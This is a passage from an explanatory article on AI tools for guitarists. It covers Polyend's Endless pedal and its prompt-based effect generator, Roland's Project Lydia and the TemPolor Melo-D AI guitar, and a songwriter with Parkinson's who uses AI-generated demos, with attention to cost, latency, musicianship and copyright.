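That program does have to keep up with the sound. The pedal's processor runs at 720 MHz, or 720 million clock cycles a second, and the sound arrives at 48,000 samples a second:

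720,000,000 ÷ 48,000 = 15,000 cycles per sample

In stereo, that leaves 7,500 cycles for each channel. A multiplication takes one or a few cycles, so a simple fuzz uses a tiny part of the budget. A convolution reverb, which imitates a real room by combining the guitar with a recording of the room's echo, can use far more. The most direct method needs one multiplication for every sample of the echo. A two-second echo has 96,000 samples, so each new sample of guitar would need 96,000 multiplications, more than six times the 15,000 cycles available for both channels together. Faster methods exist, but *Playground*, Polyend's advice to users, lists convolution reverb among the jobs that are too heavy for the pedal. It also rules out tracking the pitch of several notes at once.

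Bellamy would like the AI to be in the guitar. This arrangement would make that easier, because the guitar would need only the small processor, and the AI that wrote its effects could stay on a server. The Endless needs a supply of 200 milliamps at 9 volts, or 1.8 watts, so a 15 watt-hour phone battery could run similar electronics for about eight hours.

Project Lydia, an experimental pedal from the Japanese instrument maker Roland, does run AI while the musician plays. Roland's *Introducing Project LYDIA* explains that it uses software from the Tokyo company Neutone on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and fairly cheap computer. The software is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. It learns the character of a chosen sound, such as birdsong or a coffee machine, then rebuilds the musician's playing so that it has that character. A guitar melody might come out as whale calls. As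 with the synthesizer guitar Bellamy played in 2019, much of the tone would not come from the string.

The difficulty is that a neural network often needs a stretch of sound to work on before it can produce any. Caspe, Shier and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction*, analysed this delay in RAVE, a research model that transforms sounds in a similar way. RAVE handles sound in blocks of 2,048 samples, at 44,100 samples a second. It has to collect one block and then needs up to the length of another to process it:

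2 × 2,048 ÷ 44,100 = 0.093 seconds

For a guitarist, that delay is like standing 32 metres from the loudspeaker, and other parts of the model add to it. Caspe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which percussionists accepted a steady delay of 10 milliseconds but had a significantly worse experience at 20 milliseconds, or when the delay varied by 3 milliseconds either side of 10. A changing delay is hard to play with because the player can't learn to allow for it. Caspe and colleagues then redesigned RAVE to respond much faster, and the new model also followed pitch and loudness better, so long delays aren't inherent in neural networks.

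Roland says Lydia's software is optimised for low latency but gives no figure in its announcement. MusicRadar's *Human heartbeats can become kick drums* gives a delighted account of trying the pedal at Roland's headquarters. However, the input came from a drum machine, and a short delay is easier to miss when nobody is striking the drums. A guitarist playing fast riffs would be a better test. Roland's *Project LYDIA Phase II* describes a second version from spring 2026, with a screen, presets and built-in audio connections. Roland still calls it a technology preview, so guitarists can't yet buy one.

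### What the reviewers managed to make

MusicRadar tested the Endless by asking Playground for a glitchy looper, which records a phrase and repeats it with deliberate faults. Polyend's library had no looper code, so the AI had to write it from scratch, and Raczyński warned that "weird things" might happen. MusicRadar called the technology "undeniably impressive" but found it easy to ask for too much at once. Raczyński helped in the studio, so the test is better evidence of what Playground can do than of how well an ordinary customer could use it.

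*The AI-assisted future of guitar effects pedals?* (Guitar World, 2026) describes a week with the pedal. One request was for a distorted reverb with a gate, which cuts the sound off when it falls below a chosen level, similar to a Rainger FX pedal. The effect took about 16 minutes and one round of changes, and was very usable, though it didn't replace the Rainger. Simpler effects generally sounded better, but after a while the reverbs began to sound alike, and so did the distortions. This would be expected if Playground keeps reusing the same library code. The reviewer also preferred Polyend's ready-made effects to Playground's.

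O'Brien had more trouble with stranger requests. One prompt described a delay with narrow, highly resonant filters, which strongly boost a small band of frequencies. The first version was almost always close to howling, probably because the filters boosted some frequencies more than the delay reduced them. For example, if each echo is half the height of the last, but a filter in the same loop boosts one frequency by 8 decibels, or 2.5 times, then each echo at that frequency is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 times the height of the last. The echoes grow until something overloads, even though both settings can look reasonable on their own. That version had no feedback control, and adding one later didn't help much.

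After six versions, he switched to describing the sound he wanted, which was resonant pings that followed his guitar "almost like a string section". He got something like "a '70s synth having a nervous breakdown", which he enjoyed but hadn't asked for.

O'Brien then asked for a fuzz with random stutters and a ring modulator, an effect that multiplies the guitar signal by another wave. If the guitar plays 110 hertz and the other wave is at 300, the output contains the sum and the difference, 410 and 190 hertz, which sound metallic because they don't fit the note's harmonics. The stutters came out as fast as machine-gun fire and had no rhythm. He needed six versions, and a specific request to lock the stutters to quarter, eighth or sixteenth notes, to get what he wanted. He liked the result, though the ring modulator was still a little too quiet after he had asked for more of it every time.

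O'Brien got three effects he enjoyed and a handful of duds, and gave the Endless 6 out of 10. He would rather spend an hour building an effect by hand from the ready-made modules on his ZOIA pedal than arguing with a language model. Pedal of the Day's *Polyend ENDLESS Stereo Effects Creation Platform* (2026) is far more enthusiastic. It describes making five effects, from a drive to a tremolo, and mentions no failures. But Polyend supplied the equipment, and the article reads more like a recommendation than a test.

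O'Brien and Guitar World's reviewer found the process slow. O'Brien waited five to just over ten minutes for each version. In October, Pedal of the Day reported a similar wait of 5 to 15 minutes but didn't complain about it. Loading a file takes only seconds when it works, but O'Brien often had to unplug and restart the pedal before a new effect would run properly. Guitar World's reviewer had repeated upload failures from an iPad and estimated that getting a usable effect could take 40 minutes. A guitarist could create effects this way at home or in a studio, but not between songs.

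The pedal also holds only one effect at a time, and changing it requires connecting the pedal to another device. Someone who replaces a distortion with a reverb may also have to move the pedal to another place in the signal chain. A player who wanted ten Endless effects ready for a show would need ten pedals, which would cost $2,990.

One program can get round this limit by combining several effects, as a user confirms in the Polyend forum thread *Introducing Polyend Endless*. The example in the thread combines a chorus, a delay and a reverb, with one knob to mix in each, which leaves no knob for anything else. Polyend's larger pedal, the $599 Mess, can also now load Endless effects alongside its own, according to MusicRadar. The method itself doesn't require the limit, since a guitar with more storage could keep many finished programs and let the player switch between them by foot.

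### What a prompt costs

Published accounts differ on the price of a prompt. In *Polyend Endless*, an article for the music-equipment site Gearnews, Jef reports that each prompt costs one credit and that new owners start with 20 tokens. Guitar Pedal X puts the price at $4 to $5, so the $20 of credit included with the pedal would pay for only four or five attempts. Guitar World gives a range of $1 to $5.

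Polyend includes 2,000 tokens with each new pedal and values them at $20, so a token is worth one cent. Jef probably confused the dollars with the tokens. Polyend estimates that a simple delay costs $1 or $2 and that a complex granular looper, which chops a recording into tiny pieces, costs up to $5. Guitar Pedal X seems to have taken the top of that range as the normal price. Polyend's figures are also for a whole effect, not each prompt, and the cost depends partly on how many revisions the effect needs.

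The reviewers' actual spending is a better guide, and it puts a typical attempt at around a dollar. Guitar World's gated reverb used 107 tokens, or $1.07, apparently including the changes. O'Brien spent about $7 on seven versions of the resonant delay. He estimates a simple fuzz might cost only 20 tokens (20 cents) and a complicated looper 500 ($5).

An effect worth keeping can cost much more, because Playground charges for failures too. O'Brien used a little over 3,500 tokens to get three effects he liked, or nearly $12 each. Raczyński estimated that 2,000 tokens would produce 10 to 15 finished effects, or $1.33 to $2 each. O'Brien's requests were unusually difficult, and he was using free tokens from Polyend, which may have encouraged him to keep trying. Even so, his figure is probably more realistic for anyone who buys the pedal to make sounds that no other pedal makes.

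Polyend advises users to begin with a small idea and, if the result is far from what they wanted, to start over with a clearer prompt instead of trying to fix it. Long conversations use more tokens, and the AI may lose track of earlier requests. Raczyński told MusicRadar that the company makes no money on tokens and adds only a small markup to cover infrastructure. Polyend hopes to eventually stop using tokens. Twelve dollars is still cheap for a custom effect, and the hour of waiting will matter more to most players than the price.

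### Whether describing a sound is a skill

In Raczyński's experience, the quality of the prompt affects the result more than anything else. A user has "to be very deliberate about what you actually need", he told MusicRadar, "or you can wait for a happy accident to happen". Strings of adjectives such as "glitchy" and "warped" work less well than a description of what the effect should do, because "glitchy" could mean almost anything. An instruction such as "Cut the recorded phrase into eight equal pieces and play them in a random order" is specific enough for a programmer to start work on at once.

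Writing the second kind of prompt is a skill, because some people do it better than others and practice helps. For example, O'Brien's stutters became musical once he specified the note lengths. But the skill is closer to a pedal designer's than a guitarist's. It takes some knowledge of how effects work, and someone could be very good at it without being able to play a chord. So it does little to answer the complaint that prompting removes musicianship, which is about playing.

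Making an effect with prompts still deserves some credit. MusicRadar's writer argues that people who do this make choices about design and how the player will use the effect. Musicians have long worked in a similar way with human builders. Bellamy, for example, is credited as co-designer of a fuzz pedal that ThorpyFX builds. How much credit a person deserves surely depends on how much they specified, and someone who types "cool fuzz" and keeps the first result has designed very little.

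This skill does not guarantee success. O'Brien's first prompt for a resonant delay was precise and technical, but it failed, and so did a plainer description of the sound. Polyend is working on an agent it calls a "prompt engineer", which would turn a simple idea into engineering language before the other agents begin. If it works well, knowing the right vocabulary will matter less. The agent would still have to infer which kind of glitch the player meant, unless it prompted the player for more detail, and the player would still have to judge the result by ear.

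Prompting is also slow to learn. A player who turns a knob hears the difference immediately and can try dozens of positions in a minute. Playground takes ten minutes to make each version, so the same player hears six results an hour and pays for each. What they learn may not last, either. The gain knob on a fuzz pedal will probably do the same thing in ten years, but Polyend can change the AI models behind Playground, so a prompt that works well this year could give a different effect next year.

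On the other hand, Playground seems more likely than a text-to-tone system to surprise its user. A program written from scratch can go wrong unexpectedly, and O'Brien's hysterical synthesizer is the sort of accident that might start a song. Guitar World's reviewer came to appreciate the Endless only after giving up on familiar sounds and asking for experimental ones. The worry that prompts leave less room for accidents is therefore weaker here than for tools that only choose settings.

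Project Lydia lets musicians record a sound and train the network on it instead of describing it in words. The music-technology site CDM much prefers this to more "screen time writing prompts", because people go out to listen, record and play. The method suits guitarists who have heard the sound they want somewhere, but those who have only imagined it still have to describe it.

### How Polyend answers hostility to AI

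Polyend launched the Endless without using the term "AI" in its press material, as Guitar World's *Create and share effects that can't be found in another pedal* (2026) pointed out. The company regards the term as "radioactive", according to MusicRadar. Avoiding it was unlikely to work for long, since both publications immediately recognised that Playground used AI. The product page now answers questions about AI openly, which is a better policy.

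Raczyński's main defence is that using AI to make tools is different from using it to make music. "We hate AI slop," he told MusicRadar, using a common term for low-quality, mass-produced AI content. He thinks AI should help create tools that inspire musicians without taking away the fun of making music. This is a good answer to people who fear that AI will replace guitarists, because someone still has to play through the pedal.

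His company's answers on copyright and energy are less complete. Polyend owns the sound-processing code in its library, so nobody can accuse it of taking that code from other developers. But it leaves questions about the outside language models' training data to their suppliers, which it doesn't name, so a guitarist who wants to avoid a particular AI company can't tell whether Playground uses it. Polyend also says solar power and heat pumps make it almost self-sufficient in energy, but MusicRadar notes that this doesn't cover the outside models. Polyend thinks it's probably impossible to work out the energy used for each effect.

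Other pedal makers may have more reason to complain than guitarists do. Polyend tells users not to copy existing effects, but Guitar World's reviewer asked for something like a Rainger FX pedal and got a usable version for about a dollar. One of the launch effects, RatScreamer, blends imitations of two famous distortion pedals, the RAT and the Tube Screamer. Companies have copied one another's pedals for decades, but writing a prompt takes much less effort than designing and building a copy.

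It is too early to tell whether guitarists accept Polyend's case. The pedal won a best-in-show award at the NAMM trade show, and Raczyński says that Jonny Greenwood, the guitarist of Radiohead, wrote to him expressing interest. O'Brien doubts that a large community will form around the Endless, given how many musicians dislike AI. Comments on another product suggest that the AI label may not be the main problem. MusicRadar found that Reddit users discussing the Groundhog OnePedal, which uses AI to copy guitar tones from recordings, objected to the shortcut rather than the AI. One user thought it sad that the result would be "already someone else's sound". That criticism applies less to the Endless, at least when its owner asks for something new.

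Raczyński's distinction between tools and music is not always clear on his own pedal. During MusicRadar's visit he turned it into a synthesizer that played randomly generated rhythmic patterns, and O'Brien found drum machines in the library that play on their own. Such programs can keep playing after the guitarist stops, and the guitarist isn't choosing the notes, even if the AI wrote only the program.

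## Tools that generate the music itself

The TemPolor Melo-D, a folding "AI guitar" that RadarOnline's article on Bellamy also mentions, has generated music as its main feature, whereas self-playing rhythms are a minor feature of the Endless. The Chinese company Quwan Technology unveiled the Melo-D in September 2025, according to KrASIA's *No practice required*, and took it to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2026. It combines a guitar-shaped controller with a screen, a loudspeaker and an AI model that can write and record whole songs. Jia Shuo, who leads the team, had earlier helped develop Changya, a phone app for people who wanted to sing and accompany themselves but couldn't play an instrument.

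### One finger for a chord

In *Temporal Melo-D AI guitar review*, Pereyra found that the instrument has six illuminated paddles where the strings would be. iAfrica describes them as rubber. The player can strum or pluck them, but their vibration doesn't make the sound. Prelaunch's sales page, *Melo-D*, exaggerates when it promises "real strings" and no buttons or pads. Pereyra compared playing the Melo-D to working with a sampler, a device that plays stored sounds on command.

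Chords are much easier to finger on the Melo-D than on a real guitar, where a C major chord usually takes three fingers on three strings, and changing to G means moving all of them in time. Each fret on the Melo-D stands for a whole chord, with three variations, so the player moves one finger. GamesBeat's *Melo-D unveiled as 1st generative AI guitar* lists a beginner mode with 7 chords and an advanced mode with 21, which would fit seven frets with three variations each. Seven chords are enough for many songs, because a major key has seven basic ones. Many pop songs repeat just four chords, C, G, A minor and F.

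Lights on the neck show the player where to press, and the screen helps with timing. At 120 beats a minute, with a chord change every four beats, the player has two seconds to move a finger to the next light. The software scores the result. Stuff considers the Melo-D a musical instrument in much the same way as the plastic controller for the video game Guitar Hero.

A beginner in this mode decides very little, but the same is true of a beginner who follows sheet music. Experienced players can choose their own notes in a freestyle mode, which KrASIA reports is laid out like a real fretboard and allows single notes. Pereyra managed to pluck a melody, though the paddles were less responsive than strings.

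### What the AI model writes

Transcription leaves the fewest musical decisions to the AI. The owner uploads a recording, and GamesBeat reports that the software produces a chord chart or tablature, a diagram of where to press and which strings to pluck, in under three minutes. The chords are still the songwriter's, but arranging a song for one guitar involves some choices, because a recording with a singer, a bass and a piano contains more notes than one guitarist can play.

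The owner can also hum a tune, which the AI arranges as a guitar solo, or enter a few chords, which it builds into a full track. It can also write a complete song from a short text such as "a rainy Sunday, lonely but hopeful", choosing the melody, chords, lyrics and synthetic singer's voice. The owner can play along, but the song continues if they stop.

Pereyra enjoyed all this and liked the sounds, but complained that prompts had to be short and that there was no fine control over the finished composition, so an owner who dislikes only the bass line presumably has to ask for another version. Wallpaper*'s *These new musical devices promise to unleash the benefits of AI* is much harsher, dismissing the Melo-D as "little more than a toy" that tends to produce bland easy listening. That article came out before the Kickstarter launch and doesn't describe a hands-on test, whereas Pereyra tried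 a free sample from the manufacturer.

GamesBeat describes the Melo-D as a standalone device, but its humming feature works through a phone app. It is unclear whose music the AI learned from. In TechRadar's *A lot of musicians will be infuriated*, TemPolor says its platform is based on royalty-free music, but the company's FAQ also mentions outside AI models. TemPolor's sister service, Tunee, uses some models that artists have sued over, alleging copyright infringement. TemPolor's answers don't make clear whether the Melo-D uses those models too.

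### The Pro version

TemPolor's next model, the Melo-D Pro, concentrates on the plucking hand. *全球首款生成式AI吉他天谱乐即将推出Pro款*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), reported on 15 September 2026 that it was coming, but gave no price or release date. The model's main new feature is "rainbow fingerpicking". According to the article, the paddles' new material and structure help them detect the player's movements faster and more accurately. The screen shows six-line tablature while lights on the body guide the fingers, and the player works through plucking with one finger, plucking with several and strumming.

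Fingerpicking is a sensible skill to teach on such a device. On a real guitar, the thumb usually plays the three lowest strings, and the index, middle and ring fingers play one each of the other three. A beginner has to practise this pattern until it is automatic, and six paddles in a row can represent it fairly well. According to the article, users should build rhythm and muscle memory this way, but it reports no test of whether they do. It does report that the new version of the AI model scored highly on two systems for rating generated music, but those scores don't measure whether anyone learns to fingerpick.

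According to 钛媒体, the value of sales passed 10 million in three months and 30 million in six. The article doesn't name a currency, but the figures are almost certainly in yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, 30 million is a little over $4 million, which would be fewer than 10,000 guitars at the $449 international price. The figures probably come from the company.

The Kickstarter campaign was tiny by comparison. iAfrica reports that it raised more than $80,000, enough to buy about 200 guitars. That was about 16 times its target, but the target was only around $5,000, or a dozen guitars. The Melo-D seems to have found a real market in China, but its appeal elsewhere is still unproven.

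### A songwriter and 150 demos

Samuel Smith, a 49-year-old singer-songwriter in London, also uses AI models that generate whole recordings, but he makes far more of the decisions himself. Doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease in 2020, and he has since lost most of his ability to play guitar to tremors, stiffness and fatigue. *AI is splitting the music world* (Hasnath, 2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, describes how he made "Horizon", an instrumental on his second album, *The Art of Letting Go*. "Horizon" is the only one of the album's eight tracks on which the story reports him using AI.

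Smith hums a rough melody into his phone and uploads it to Suno or Udio, two services that generate music. He adds a prompt describing the instruments, mood and style, along with his own lyrics if the song has words. The AI then produces a full recording, filling in whatever he didn't hum, such as the chords, the bass and the details of the playing.

Smith said it often took "50, 100, 150 attempts", and a lot of editing, to get a recording close to his music. He plays the resulting demo to session musicians to show them what he has in mind, and they record the piece themselves. None of the AI's audio was meant for the final mix of "Horizon".

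The album's producer, the Grammy-winning pianist Matt Rollings, assembled the musicians. The guitarist Julian Lage played on "Horizon", and Smith unexpectedly played on it too. Smith hadn't been able to play for months, but in the studio his arm loosened for about ten minutes, long enough to record a duet, which he called "the last breath of my guitar playing".

### Who does the creative work

A common complaint about generative music is that the AI does the creative work. How far that is true depends on which decisions the person keeps:

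| Decision | Melo-D song from a typed mood | Melo-D solo from a hummed tune | Smith's "Horizon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | AI | Owner | Smith |
| Chords and accompaniment | AI | Mostly AI | AI in the demo, people on the record |
| Which version to keep | Owner | Owner | Smith, after many attempts |
| Final performance | AI, with the owner playing along | Owner, following the lights | Session musicians and Smith |

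The complaint is fair for a song generated from a typed mood. GamesBeat describes a similar feature, AI Jam, in which the owner picks from menus. It mentions ten tones and names six styles and five moods. That makes 300 combinations, and choosing one conveys about as much information as answering eight yes-or-no questions. The AI supplies the rest of the piece. Humming a tune of 16 notes, each from a scale of eight, conveys as much as 48 such answers, because each note takes three. These counts don't measure whether the tune is good, but they show how little of a song the owner can specify from menus.

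The same arithmetic suggests that Smith deserves credit mainly for the melody and for the changes he makes between attempts because he already knows roughly what the piece should sound like. His patience matters less, since picking one demo out of 128 provides only as much information as answering seven yes-or-no questions. Someone who kept the prettiest of 150 random songs would have good taste but wouldn't have written anything.

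Smith's own account, by contrast, slightly understates the AI's role. "I upload my music; AI does not create my music," he told Hasnath. That is right about the melody and the recording people can buy, but the demos contained notes he had neither hummed nor played. If a musician kept a chord from a demo, the record includes a chord that the AI generated, even though it includes none of the AI's audio. Hasnath doesn't report how closely the players followed the demos. Session musicians routinely change what they hear, and players as good as Lage would surely have felt free to do so.

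Some of the creative work also belongs to people who never took part, because music generators learn patterns of melody, harmony and rhythm from large collections of recordings. Three major record companies sued Suno and Udio over this in June 2024. Universal has since settled with Udio, and Warner with Suno, and both services deny infringement. In February 2026 a group of musicians and activists published an open letter headed "So no to Suno". They welcomed AI as a tool for creation but objected to the mass release of AI songs, which they said would dilute human musicians' royalties. Smith's demos don't dilute royalties, since he used them only to brief his collaborators, but the AI that made them still learned from other people's recordings.

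### Access for disabled musicians and beginners

Smith described his choice as "Don't play, don't be creative, or find a way out". He could also have hummed the tune to Rollings or paid an arranger. But an arranger costs money and would probably lose patience well before the hundredth version, and some ideas are easier to try in private. Ruaidhri Mannion, a composer who teaches at Brunel University of London, told Hasnath that such tools could give people the confidence to approach an ensemble or an orchestra, and compared them to affordable recording software, which has let more people make music in recent decades.

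A disabled person who types a mood into a generator has composed no more of the result than anyone else who does so. But this matters less when the alternative is giving up, because a tool can then be worth having even if it takes over part of the creative work. Smith's case also shows a weakness in judging musicianship by what a person can physically do with a guitar, as RadarOnline's source does. By that standard, Smith lost most of his musicianship to Parkinson's, yet he was still writing tunes and could still tell when a demo was wrong.

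One experienced songwriter with a Grammy-winning producer isn't representative of disabled musicians in general. The Melo-D might help someone who can move only one finger of the fretting hand, but a tremor could trigger its paddles. Its reviewers don't appear to have tried it with disabled players.

Older beginners have already taken up other smart instruments. 东方财富网's *智能乐器降低学习门槛 国产新品丰富全球消费市场供给* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, describes a band of middle-aged and elderly people rehearsing in a Shenzhen park with electronic wind instruments whose tone and pitch they can change by voice. The band's teacher said that attendance had grown and that complete beginners quickly felt a sense of achievement. Musicians are therefore already using voice control, though a park is much quieter than an arena. Voice control would also suit a guitarist whose fingers are too stiff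 for small knobs.

### Whether easier tools leave skills unlearned

Guitar World argues that a beginner who can play a perfect chord on the Melo-D with one finger has no reason to learn the three-finger shape. It concludes that the skills the Melo-D teaches for a real guitar "might be minimal", though it could build timing and confidence. Mannion worries more broadly that relying too much on technology could deprive musicians of the trial and error, and the frustration, through which they develop. Both views are informed opinions rather than measured findings.

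The usual reply is that most beginners never acquire the skills anyway. Fender has said that 90 per cent of new guitarists give up within a year, which would leave ten out of every 100. If the Melo-D drew two of those ten away from real strings but led five of the other 90 to take them up, there would be 13 guitarists instead of ten. The two and the five are invented figures, and the balance could easily go the other way. None of the Melo-D's reviewers followed a beginner on to a six-string guitar, so their reviews can't show whether it would lead to more guitarists or fewer.

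The design of the tool probably matters more than whether it contains AI. Enya Music's new Cyber-G Pro is even easier to start on than the Melo-D, according to *打破边界，重塑声学未来* (2026), a promotional article on the news site 中华网 (China.com). In its simplest mode, the player can press anywhere on the neck and only has to strum in time. A later mode lets the player practise chord shapes and strumming separately, and sensors in the guitar report chord mistakes immediately. If that works as described, the guitar helps less as the player improves. The guitar also suggests melodies and chord progressions based on a mood or style, but the article describes no later stage in which the player learns to do without these suggestions.

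Composing may therefore be the skill most at risk. Smith could reject 149 demos because he had spent years writing songs on guitar and knew what he wanted to hear. Someone who starts with the generator has to develop that judgement another way, and it is hard to know what to reject when every version sounds polished.
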